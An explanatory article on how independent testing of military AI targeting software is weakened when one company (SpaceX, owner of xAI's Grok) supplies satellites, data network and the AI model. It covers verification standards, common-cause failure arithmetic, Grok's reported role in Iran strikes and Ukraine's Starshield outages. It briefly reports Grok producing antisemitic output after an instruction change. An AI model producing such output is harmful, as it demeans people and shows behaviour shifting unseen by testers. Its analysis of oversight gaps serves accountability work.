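# Independent verification when one firm supplies both military AI and its data infrastructure

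## The layers of a targeting chain and what makes a check independent

A targeting chain, which soldiers often call the kill chain, is the series of steps an armed force takes to detect an object, decide whether to strike it, and assess the result. It has three technical layers. The sensing layer consists of the satellites, radars, drones and other instruments that detect objects. The relay layer is the network that carries their data. The decision-support layer is the software, now often built on AI, that turns the data into detections, target lists or advice for a human operator.

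The three layers can come from different companies, or one company can supply two or more of them. The second arrangement is a single-supplier chain, and it creates a problem for checking. Suppose an army wants to know how often its AI software mistakes civilian aircraft for military ones. It needs the software's inputs, a record of its outputs, and separate knowledge of what was in the sky. If the software company also runs the satellites and the network, all of that may come from the company whose product is being tested. This problem of testing and accountability arises whatever one thinks about using AI in war.

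### One aircraft track, from satellite to operator

Suppose a chartered cargo plane is crossing a strait at 250 metres per second, and the radio that should broadcast its identity has broken. A radar satellite passes overhead, detects a moving object and reports a position, speed, heading and time. The sensing layer's role is to report that something is there. The typical failure at this layer is a missed detection, either because no satellite is in view or because the plane's echo is lost among echoes from the waves. Missed detections are hard to find later because they leave no record, and nothing further down the chain looks wrong.

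The relay layer passes the report between satellites and down to a command post. It fails when the report arrives late, loses parts or changes on the way. If an aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, a position that is 40 seconds old is 10 kilometres out. If the network drops several reports in a row, the track has a gap, and software that joins the pieces may give the cargo plane the history of a military transport that crossed its path.

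The decision-support software compares the joined track with known patterns and attaches a label, usually with a confidence score, such as "military transport, 94%". If the label is wrong, nobody can tell from the label alone whether the software is poor or whether it worked as designed on a bad track.

The last layer is the operator, who sees a symbol on a screen and must decide how to respond. The danger is that the operator trusts the symbol when they shouldn't. *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* (The Space Review, 2026), an essay on the American strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, describes a public demonstration of Maven, the targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In it, three mouse clicks turned a detection into a formal strike package. An operator working at that pace is unlikely to ask how old a position is unless the screen shows its age.

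The essayist argues more broadly that people who debate AI in war are looking at the wrong layer. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and radar, all of which depend on satellites in some way, so the AI is "entirely downstream of the space layer". Without satellites, the software processes old data "with high confidence and zero situational awareness". The essay is about enemy attacks on satellites and contains no error rates. But the software depends on satellites in the same way when nobody attacks them, and an error at the top of the chain reaches it looking like any other input.

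### What a check consists of

Verification checks whether a system like this meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. The usual reference is IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2005) describes verification as "building the software correctly" and validation as solving "the right problem". NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the framework that the US space agency's own software checkers follow, uses the same definitions. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software observed that practitioners no longer try to separate the two.

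The distinction between verification and validation matters for targeting software. Suppose the specification requires correct labels on 95% of a library of clean radar tracks. The software scores 96% and passes verification. In service, though, operators need correct labels on tracks that arrive with gaps and 40-second delays. The software could fail validation badly without anyone having broken the contract.

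For this reason IEEE wants checkers to examine software together with its environment, its operators, its hardware and the other software around it. Among other things, they should establish that the software tells the operator its true condition, which for the cargo plane would include the age of the position, and that errors do not spread from one component to the next, as the badly joined track did. NASA asks its analysts to consider whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. Testing with a library of clean tracks covers only part of this, because it leaves out adverse conditions.

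A checker also needs ground truth and logs. Ground truth is what was really there, according to a source other than the system under test, such as the charter company's flight records or a coastal radar that belongs to someone else. Logs are records of what a system received, did and sent. An investigator can use them to establish, for example, that the position report left the satellite at 14:02:10, reached the software at 14:02:50 and got its label a second later, and that the operator accepted the label at 14:03:05. The investigator needs ground truth to tell whether the label was right, and logs to work out which layer caused an error.

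Logs also need protection against alteration. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs of a system's actions and decisions among the checks on human oversight. Any later change to such a log leaves a trace. The Act does not cover military systems, but the requirement carries over to them easily. Tamper-evidence protects a record only after someone has made it, so it would not reveal the dropped reports if the company that runs the network never recorded them.

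### Three kinds of independence

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is verification and validation done by a body separate from the developer. IEEE distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and an organisation can have one without the others.

Technical independence means that the checkers did not help to build the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. If they test the aircraft software on the developer's simulator, and that simulator never drops a report, the test repeats the developer's assumption of a perfect network and the software passes. IEEE warns against checks that rely on "the same assumptions or development environment that masked the error". Its standard lets checkers share a simulator when a second one would cost too much, as long as they test the simulator first. For off-the-shelf tools with a long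 history of use, the standard waives that test and emphasizes verifying the input data. In a single-supplier chain, outsiders may be unable to verify that data.

Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developer's approval. Big programmes often lose it by hiring a prime integrator, a lead contractor that manages the whole development and also hires the checkers. If the checkers find that labels go wrong on delayed tracks, they report this to the company responsible for the network, which can rule that network delay is outside the scope of the software test. IEEE calls this arrangement modified IV&V and considers managerial independence compromised but technical and financial independence intact. The National Academies committee noted that checkers and developers take both direction and money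 from the same organisation, and concluded that technical independence is incomplete as well. The committee's view is more convincing, at least where the integrator also owns the data the checkers work on.

Financial independence means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget. A developer that controls it and is running late can cancel the trials on degraded data and spend the money on fixing bugs. It is more common for the developer to supply part of the checkers' funding than to take their money outright. When the committee looked at the Shuttle, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme, but got part of its funds for this work from the programme.

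An arrangement with all three kinds of independence is called classical IV&V. The committee's example was the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. IEEE associates the classical form with software whose failure could cost lives, and software that labels aircraft for possible attack clearly fits that description. Use of the standard is voluntary, and its passage on independence is an informative annex, so none of this is binding by itself. The current edition, IEEE (2025), extends the standard from software to whole systems and hardware, which better suits a chain of satellites, networks and code.

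Independence also slows verification. Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that IV&V had caught errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that findings took longer to arrive the further the checkers were from the developers. This is a serious objection for software that changes every few weeks, because a thorough report may describe a version no longer in use.

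Accounting and computer security have a related but simpler rule called separation of duties, under which no single party may both carry out a sensitive action and approve or check it. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. The stricter two-person rule lets any authorised user start an operation but requires a different one to complete it. Under the federal security control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, staff who manage access to a system should not also manage its audit records, and organisations have to look at all their systems together because a breach of the rule can span several. This matters for targeting chains because a company might separate duties within its satellite business and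 within its software business, and still be the only party that holds both sets of records.

### Why a single supplier weakens the checks

In the cargo plane example, one company might run the network and another might have written the software. The network company's log shows when it sent the report, and the software company's log shows when the report arrived. If the logs disagree by 40 seconds, somebody asks why. When one company holds both logs, the discrepancy still exists, but only that company's staff are in a position to find it, and they decide whether to mention it.

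Engineers who work on both systems, or who work closely together, also tend to share assumptions. They use the same library of aircraft signatures, the same clock standard and the same idea of what a normal track looks like. If the library lacks a type of cargo plane, the satellite's onboard filter and the ground software can make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

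Independence also depends on incentives. When different companies supply the layers, each has a reason to show that a fault lies in another company's layer, and the resulting disputes produce evidence. A company that supplies every layer has no other supplier to blame, and a fault anywhere in the chain threatens all of its contracts.

Control of the evidence is probably the worst of these problems, because it limits what everyone else can do. An outside tester needs raw sensor data, relay logs, a record of which software version was running, and permission to use all of it. IEEE foresaw that checkers of reused software might not get the material they need, and it ranked alternative methods. Black-box testing, which means feeding the software a range of inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers, is near the top. Checkers can also review the developer's own test results, though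 IEEE concedes that this is "not a totally independent analysis". Black-box testing is the better choice, but it works only if the tester can get realistic inputs and ground truth from somewhere other than the supplier.

Having one company own every layer also has advantages: there are fewer interfaces to get wrong, and the company's engineers can trace a fault from end to end without negotiating access. Using two companies doesn't guarantee independence, since both may have trained their software on the same public images. Independence depends on how much the checks have in common, and ownership is only a rough guide to that. A military that receives the raw sensor data directly and keeps its own logs retains much of the independence it would otherwise lose, even if one company built everything.

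Weak checking is easily confused with two other worries about the same companies. One is price, because a supplier without rivals can charge more. The other is cut-off, because the supplier, or the government behind it, could restrict or end the service. The Space Review's essayist traces Iran's move to BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, back to a worry of this kind in Beijing, which concluded after the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis that it could not risk depending on American satellites. A company could charge a fair price and never interrupt the service, and its customer might still be unable to tell whether the labels are right.

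The remedies differ as well. Competition or price terms address cost. A standby network protects against a cut-off, but it helps with checking only if someone compares its data with the main network's. An independent laboratory cannot keep a network running, even if it has every log. A second set of sensors in daily use is one of the few purchases that would help with both cut-off and checking, because it provides a fallback and a source of ground truth.

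### How much a shared cause costs

Reliability engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several failed together. In one example, two pressure sensors share a single pipe tapping. If one sensor breaks, the other will catch the problem, but if solids plug the tapping, both go wrong. Two checks that read the same company's data feed have much the same weakness. To find coupling factors, Rausand advises looking for similarities, including the same design, software, staff, procedures and environment.

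The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of an item's failures that have a common cause. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of the errors in a stream of aircraft labels. If the checks are fully independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1%. Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses come from a cause that they share. Each check's 10% splits into 3% shared and 7% separate. Both miss an error whenever the shared cause strikes, and also when their separate misses happen to coincide:

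$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2 = 0.03 + 0.07^2 = 0.0349$$

Here Q is the miss rate of a single check. Both checks miss about 3.5% of the time, three and a half times the rate for independent checks. The shared cause accounts for about 3 percentage points of that, and separate misses that happen to coincide account for the other 0.5.

The natural response is to add another check, and the same arithmetic gives the result for three, each with the same 10% miss rate.

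| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Errors per 1,000 that pass two checks | Errors per 1,000 that pass three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 2 |
| 10% | 18 | 11 |
| 30% | 35 | 30 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

If the checks are independent, the third removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. At a beta of 30%, it removes about one in seven. Further checks can't bring the total below 30 per 1,000, because every check misses those 30. A customer who buys a third review from a team using the same data feed therefore gains very little.

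The 10% and 30% figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any military system. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating beta in industrial safety equipment. According to Rausand, it gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, so 30% is well above the usual engineering range. It is hard to say whether 30% is too high for two software reviews that share their data, simulator and funder. Common-cause failures are rare, which makes beta difficult to estimate even for industrial equipment.

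The model is also crude. It assumes that a shared cause defeats every check, never just two out of three, so the last column is somewhat pessimistic. It also holds each check's total miss rate fixed, so when beta falls, the separate misses rise to compensate. In practice, a customer who removed a shared cause, for instance by giving one team its own sensor data, would probably lower that team's total miss rate too, and would gain more than the table suggests. The IEC checklist is a fair guide to where such gains might be found. Its questions cover, among other things, physical separation, differences in technology and design, and whether different people maintain the equipment.

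## SpaceX: satellites, data network and AI model from one company

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has a contract or a product in all three layers of a targeting chain. In the last week of May 2026, the US Space Force ordered from SpaceX a constellation of satellites that track aircraft and a satellite network that carries military data. In February, SpaceX had bought xAI, another Musk company, whose AI model Grok the Pentagon uses in its targeting software. The three products are at very different stages, and the Space Force did not mention Grok when it announced the two satellite deals. These contracts make a chain from SpaceX's sensors to its AI possible, but it doesn't exist yet.

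| Layer | Product | Agreement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | SB-AMTI, satellites that track aircraft | $4.16 billion other transaction agreement, 29 May 2026 | Contracted; constellation due by 2028 |
| Relay | Space Data Network Backbone, formerly MILNET | $2.29 billion firm-fixed-price order under an other transaction agreement, 26 May 2026 | Contracted; working prototype due by the end of 2027 |
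| Decision support | Grok, a large language model | $200 million contract, July 2025; agreement for classified networks, 1 May 2026 | In use |

### From the satellites to the AI model

The largest purchase is in the sensing layer. Air forces have long tracked moving aircraft from radar planes such as the E-3 Sentry, which an enemy with long-range missiles can threaten or keep at a distance. The Space Force also wants to track aircraft from orbit, through its Space-Based Airborne Moving Target Indicator (SB-AMTI) programme. According to DefenseScoop's *SpaceX wins $4B deal to accelerate deployment of aircraft-tracking satellites* (2026), the satellites should follow planes, drones and cruise missiles continuously, and they give the service a second option if budget limits end the E-7 Wedgetail, the radar plane that would succeed the E-3.

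SpaceX won a $4.16 billion other transaction agreement in a competition, according to *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*, published by Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm. This US contract form for prototypes is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, and it also affects how the Pentagon tests the result. The command described the whole system as a combination of sensors in space, communication links and processing on the ground. The programme therefore already extends beyond sensing, although the command did not specify how much of the links and processing SpaceX will build.

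Three days earlier the same acquisition office had ordered the relay layer. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Advances Space Data Network Backbone for Global Warfighter Connectivity* describes a mesh of satellites in low orbit, joined by optical links, that will carry large volumes of data between the military's sensors and its weapons. The price is fixed, so SpaceX pays for any overruns. According to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX wins $2.29B to speed Space Force’s LEO communications ‘backbone’*, the choice of SpaceX was no surprise, because the Backbone builds on Starshield, the military version of its Starlink internet satellites, but the size of the order was unexpected. The 2026 budget had included $277 million for the project, and for 2027 the Space Force asked for $1.5 billion for research and $1.6 billion for procurement.

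The Backbone network began as MILNET, a joint effort with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Gives SpaceX $2.29 Billion for ‘Backbone’ of New Data Network* cites press reports from 2025 that SpaceX was MILNET's only contractor. Space Systems Command would not tell the magazine how many satellites the Backbone will have, or whether the 2027 prototype will use spacecraft already in orbit. Budget documents show plans to buy 13 satellites in 2026 and 21 in 2027. A spokesperson said the government will own and operate the network, so it can keep its own logs.

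The Pentagon chose Grok before it became part of SpaceX. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave awards to several leading American AI developers, including xAI, Grok's developer. CDAO said then that it was offering AI models inside several of its data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Department of Defense and Grok AI* (2025), a critic put xAI's contract at $200 million and complained that it had come days after Grok glorified Hitler.

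SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, dates the merger with xAI to 2 February 2026. It treats the two as "entities under common control" because Musk already controlled both. The merger therefore changed the incentives at the top very little, but it put the satellites and the model into one company, with one set of accounts and one board.

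The Pentagon has widened its use of Grok since then. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, to put AI on classified networks, and on 31 August it added Grok to GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI service for staff. The U.S. Department of War's *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil* lists office work such as market research and supply chain management, on sensitive but unclassified data. SpaceX now sells both its satellites and its AI model to the government under the Starshield brand.

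Two of the three layers therefore work in some form today. Grok runs inside the Pentagon's systems, and Starlink, the commercial network, guided American attack drones in the war against Iran. SpaceX supplies enough layers to meet this reference's definition of a single-supplier chain, but it is unclear whether the data on any one target has ever passed through both its network and its model.

### The sworn declaration on Grok and Iran

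The best-known claim about Grok's part in the war comes from an air pollution case. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in a federal court in Mississippi. The NAACP alleged that xAI runs gas turbines without the necessary permits to power the data centres behind Grok, and asked for penalties of up to $124,426 per day of violation and an order to stop the turbines until xAI had the permits.

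On 15 June the government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) came with a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November (Soldier Systems, 2026). The declaration was meant to persuade a judge that cutting the power to Grok would hurt the military, so Stanley had good reason to stress how much the Pentagon relies on the model and no particular reason to describe its mistakes.

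Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". The Pentagon uses the Grok Gov Model, a derivative of the commercial product, and Stanley wrote that this model has features no other leading model has. Stanley listed it as one of four proprietary models capable of supporting national security work, and one of three equipped for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. Stanley also wrote that many tools that depend on it would be severely harmed if the Pentagon could not deploy, refine and upgrade it.

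According to Stanley, "MSS frontier workflows" enabled American forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (The Debrief, 2026). The term refers to work processes in the Maven Smart System that use the most advanced AI models. Stanley called the strikes a testament to the efficiency that the Grok Gov Model made possible.

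That works out at about one target every three minutes. In Stanley's wording, the workflows enabled the strikes and Grok improved the efficiency by an unstated amount. Others gave Grok more credit as they repeated the claim. The Justice Department's memorandum said that Grok, "through" Maven, had enabled the strikes. The Debrief's introduction to its own story went further, describing the chatbot as firing the missiles. Anyone citing the figure of 2,000 should go back to Stanley's wording.

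Stanley had described the same campaign a month earlier without mentioning Grok. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. The two accounts are compatible, since Grok could be a component of Maven that Stanley left out to keep the statement short. Still, the difference suggests that the later account emphasized Grok partly because of the lawsuit.

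Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military also used another company's model, Anthropic's Claude, in its attack on Iran, although President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) lists planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations among Claude's uses, and says staff probably reached it through the platforms of Palantir, Maven's developer. According to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an Agence France-Presse report carried by Space War, Maven originally ran on Claude, and in March the government acknowledged it was still using Claude in the war.

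Stanley's sentence about the 96 hours gives no dates. If they were the first days of the war, two rival models may have been running in the same platform at once, and nobody could tell which model was used for which strikes without Maven's logs.

The declaration gives even less detail about what Grok did. Stanley wrote that the model supports missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". A language model in a targeting platform might summarise intelligence reports, search old documents for mentions of a site, draft the paperwork for a strike, or rank targets by priority. These jobs carry very different risks. A badly drafted form might delay a planner by ten minutes, while a summary that omits the date of an old report might put a building on the target list years after its use had changed. A tester would need to know which job Grok had before choosing what to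 measure. The eWeek article *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* could report only that the filing did not describe the model as acting independently.

Information on accuracy is missing too. In the May statement to Congress, Stanley wrote that the war was validating the Pentagon's approach in real time and that the question was no longer "whether it works". But a count of munitions measures pace, not how many of the 2,000 targets the software or its operators identified correctly. To check that, an investigator needs ground truth about each target, and Common Dreams pointed out that Stanley identified none of them. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether AI had helped select an Iranian girls' school that American forces bombed on the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people. The declaration neither connects Grok with that strike nor rules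 out a connection.

The court is unlikely to find out either. The government's lawyers argued that a judge may not review its reasons for wanting the case dismissed. If the judge agrees, the suit ends without anyone cross-examining Stanley. The environmental law group Earthjustice rejected the whole argument in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, and its director of enforcement wrote there that the case "isn't about national security". The NAACP tried to have the government's request struck out, but in July the government was still defending its right to intervene, according to MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026).

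### How much of the chain belongs to others

Maven, the software that operators look at, belongs to Palantir rather than SpaceX. Fudan University researchers, citing a May report, noted that Stanley credited Palantir's platform with the strike missions when speaking at a technology expo. Palantir's ownership is probably the most useful limit on SpaceX's position for verification, because Maven can record each question Grok answers there, the data that went with it and the answer. A tester could then use records held outside SpaceX, as long as Palantir or the military keeps them and lets the tester see them.

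Grok also has substitutes, though perhaps fewer than the Pentagon's announcements suggest. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX and seven other firms: OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Six weeks later, Stanley counted only three providers equipped for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, and expected that to last for the foreseeable future because certification takes enormous resources. An agreement to deploy a model evidently doesn't mean that staff can rely on it yet. Replacing a model can also take a long time, as the military was still using Claude after the government had banned it.

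In their filing, the government's lawyers quoted a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". They also argued that losing one vendor's model would severely damage many of the Pentagon's tools. If both claims are true, the Pentagon still depends on single vendors more than it would like.

The Space Force has started to diversify its suppliers in the sensing layer. SpaceX is one of nine companies in a pool that can compete for SB-AMTI work, and in August 2026 the service made three more awards from that pool, totaling $615 million. Two went to Rocket Lab and STR, and the service withheld the third company's name for security reasons (Space Systems Command, *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards*). Novelly (2026) called the awards a hedge in *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking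 satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*, but the hedge is modest, since SpaceX still holds about 87% of the money awarded so far. Its agreement is also for a working constellation, while the other three are for maturing and demonstrating new technology.

They could be more useful for checking than the sums imply. Colonel Ryan Frazier, the acting head of the acquisition office, said that the new partners are exploring "fundamentally different ways" to track aircraft. If two constellations with different kinds of sensor watch the same airspace, one has a fair chance of detecting an aircraft that the other misses. This would lower the share of errors with a common cause, but only if the Space Force operates the second system in earnest and routinely compares the two sets of tracks.

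The Backbone will work alongside the Transport Layer, a set of communication satellites that belongs to the Space Development Agency, another Pentagon body. Some tracks could therefore travel by a route that SpaceX did not build, but it is hard to guess how many, since the Backbone's role is to carry the heavy traffic.

### The case for buying an integrated system

Space Systems Command says it buys this way mainly for speed. It argues that enemy missiles increasingly threaten radar planes and that commanders soon need another way to watch the sky. SpaceX has promised a data network in about 19 months and a tracking constellation in under three years. It can do so partly because it already mass-produces satellites and launches them on its own rockets, and the Backbone adapts a design that is already in orbit. The Space Force calls this making use of "established industry capacity", and the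 argument is strong because a firm that had to design a satellite, build a factory and book launches would take years longer.

Another argument for using one supplier is that it makes one firm responsible for how the layers work together. In the example of the cargo plane whose position reached the software 40 seconds late, if different firms had made the satellite, the network and the software, each might have met its own specification and the total delay could still have been too long. The government would then have to find the cause, decide which contract to change and pay for the change. A single firm is responsible for the total delay and can also move work between layers, for instance by processing data on the satellite so that the network has less to carry. SpaceX takes this idea further than the Space Force does. When it announced the purchase of xAI, it said it was creating a "vertically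 integrated innovation engine".

In its announcements, the Space Force says nearly the opposite. "We will not leverage any one single provider," Frazier said in the release announcing the $4.16 billion award. For the data network, the service has set up a consortium of companies to work on integration. It also says that it awarded both contracts competitively and that more awards will follow. By this account, SpaceX is the first of several suppliers and was chosen because it was ready.

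Integration helps most between the satellites and the network, because the two systems have to work closely together and any delay makes the reported position less accurate. It does little for the AI model, which receives its data after the track has reached the ground. The Pentagon could therefore use SpaceX's satellites and network for speed and still get its labels, and the checking of those labels, from someone else without losing much time.

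Some criticism of these arrangements is about the supplier's ownership, business interests and position as a sole source, rather than whether the label on a track is correct. In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to the defence secretary about reports that Chinese investors secretly held stakes in SpaceX. *Warren, Kim Warn That Undisclosed Investments in SpaceX by Chinese Interests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) describes the company as often the sole source of critical technology, and cites Musk's business interests in China as a possible conflict.

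*Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, July 2026) criticizes the Pentagon for not telling Congress or the public how it uses these AI tools. The Stanley declaration supports this criticism, since Grok's part in the war became public only through a lawsuit about air pollution, and even then its tasks were not disclosed.

Soon after the 2025 contracts, AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf replied directly to the argument from speed. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf argued that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Khlaaf pointed to Grok's antisemitic output that July, which followed a change to the instructions that xAI gives the model. The change altered Grok's behaviour overnight, so a test from the week before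 would no longer have described it accurately.

### Prices, revenue and control

A buyer can insist on logs, raw data and outside testers only if it has some bargaining power. The best public evidence on the Pentagon's bargaining power with SpaceX is a price dispute. Jeans (2026), in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, reported for Reuters that SpaceX executives met Pentagon officials within weeks of the first strikes on Iran and asked for more money. The military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for its Starlink connections, but SpaceX argued that it was using a higher tier of service, worth closer to $25,000. The dispute concerned LUCAS drones, cheap American aircraft that circle over an area and then dive onto a target, which had begun to make visible gains in the war. The two sides also disagreed over the price of a plan to give Iranians direct satellite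 connections on their phones.

SpaceX may well have been right about the tier, and a supplier is entitled to charge for what a customer uses. But the timing shows its bargaining power. It proposed a fivefold price increase in the middle of a campaign that depended on the service, when the Pentagon could hardly move its drones to another network. A customer in that position would also find it hard to demand access to a supplier's internal records if the contract did not already provide for it. Jeans's account contains no sign that SpaceX withheld data or threatened to cut off the service. Ukraine's Starshield disruption in late 2026 bears more directly on that separate worry.

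The Pentagon should be in a better position with the Backbone than it was with the drones, because the price is fixed and the government will own the satellites. The best time to ask for data access is when the Pentagon signs a contract, and it still has bargaining power because there are more SB-AMTI awards to come.

SpaceX also depends on the US government, which accounts for about a fifth of its revenue, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Losing that revenue would hurt, but the company earns enough elsewhere that it can push back. In its share-offering documents, quoted in Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*, the company warns that "we may prioritize our own launch payloads over additional U.S. government contracts". It wants the launches for data centres in orbit. The word "additional" limits the warning to new business, so it does not threaten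 the two agreements of May 2026, but it would matter when the Space Force wants replacement satellites or a larger constellation.

The same documents present defence as a source of growth. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) lists target tracking, optical and radio reconnaissance and early missile warning among Starshield's advertised abilities. SpaceX therefore markets its military satellites as sensors as well as relays, even apart from the SB-AMTI order.

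The filing's discussion of conflicts of interest is mainly about Musk. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) highlights the risk that the founder's outside entanglements, from a role in the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive to disputes in Brazil, could damage the company's government business. SpaceX's charter also frees Musk and certain directors from having to bring some business opportunities to the company. These warnings are for shareholders, but a military customer faces a different conflict because the company would hold the evidence on its own performance.

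Musk's control of SpaceX makes that conflict harder to manage internally. He has about 85% of the votes, according to Semafor, and SpaceX told investors that it would use exemptions from some governance rules, as Nasdaq allows companies with a controlling shareholder to do. SpaceX could put its satellite records and its AI records under different managers, as separation of duties would normally require, but those managers would still answer to Musk, who controls the election of the board that is supposed to supervise them.

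### Which checks would depend on SpaceX's data

If the Pentagon joined the layers, an SB-AMTI satellite would detect the cargo plane, the Backbone would carry the report, and Grok, inside Maven, would give the operator a probable identification. Nothing public indicates that Grok labels aircraft tracks today. Most of the checks below depend on who will keep the raw sensor data and who may see it, which neither of the Space Force's May announcements covers.

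| Check on the track | What it would need from SpaceX | What could stand in for SpaceX's data |
|---|---|---|
| Did the satellites miss an aircraft? | Raw sensor data and records of which areas the satellites covered | Radar planes, ground radars, or satellites from the other SB-AMTI companies |
| Was the reported position right, and how old was it? | The satellite's orbit, clock and processing records | Test flights by military aircraft that record their own positions |
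| Did the network delay or lose a report? | Transmission records from the Backbone satellites | Logs that the government keeps as the network's operator |
| Did the software join the right reports into one track? | Every report it received, including those it rejected | Another company's tracking software, but only with the same raw data |
| Was Grok's label right? | The model's version, instructions and internal settings | Maven's record of inputs and answers, together with ground truth such as flight records |
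| Did an update change the results? | Version histories for the satellites, network and model | A fixed set of test tracks that the military reruns after each update |
| Which layer caused the error? | All of these records, with clocks that agree | Arrival times that the government logs at each point where it receives the data |

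## Ukraine's Starshield disruption in late 2026

In October and again in November 2026, Ukrainian forces reported that SpaceX's Starshield service was cutting off drones that flew faster than about 161 km/h (100 mph). SpaceX, the Pentagon and the White House gave conflicting explanations, and the cause was still in dispute in early December. The problem was in the communications relay, and nobody blamed an AI model. But Ukraine faced the same difficulty as a tester whose AI and data infrastructure come from one supplier. It could see that its links had failed, but other parties held most of the records needed to explain why.

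Ukraine uses two SpaceX services, Starlink and Starshield. According to Ravid's *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (2026), commercial Starlink supports communications and logistics. Ukraine gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government and uses it to fly reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian attack drones. The Pentagon has also bought dedicated Starshield satellites, but the communications service runs over ordinary Starlink satellites, with its own terminals and stronger encryption, according to Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026). Starshield's use of Starlink satellites explains much of the later argument about who controls the service.

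### October: ten days under a speed cap

On the night of 13–14 October, terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose their connections, and several missions failed. Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications specialist who advises President Zelensky, put the speed limit at 100 mph and said that Ukraine's forces had received no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Civilian terminals kept working without the limit, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua's *SpaceX обмежила швидкість Starlink для ЗСУ* (2026).

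Operators reported different speed thresholds. Most reports put the limit at about 160 km/h, but an airborne corps near Huliaipole lost its links for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110–120 km/h. A drone at that speed covers between 300 and 670 metres during such a gap. Marszałkowski (2026), in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine's drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX*, relayed unconfirmed reports of failures at 60–70 km/h. The limit may have differed from place to place, or operators may have blamed it for ordinary signal loss. Investigators could tell which only from logs of speed, position and time.

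On 24 October Ukraine's Defence Ministry said that links were stable again above 400 km/h, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026). NV's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry reports Starlink terminals working again* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces had "observed" the recovery, which suggests that they learned of the repair by flying, as they had learned of the fault.

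Some corroboration comes from outside Ukraine's government. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote to Musk that congressional staff in Ukraine had experienced the October throttling.

### November: failed missions and a denial

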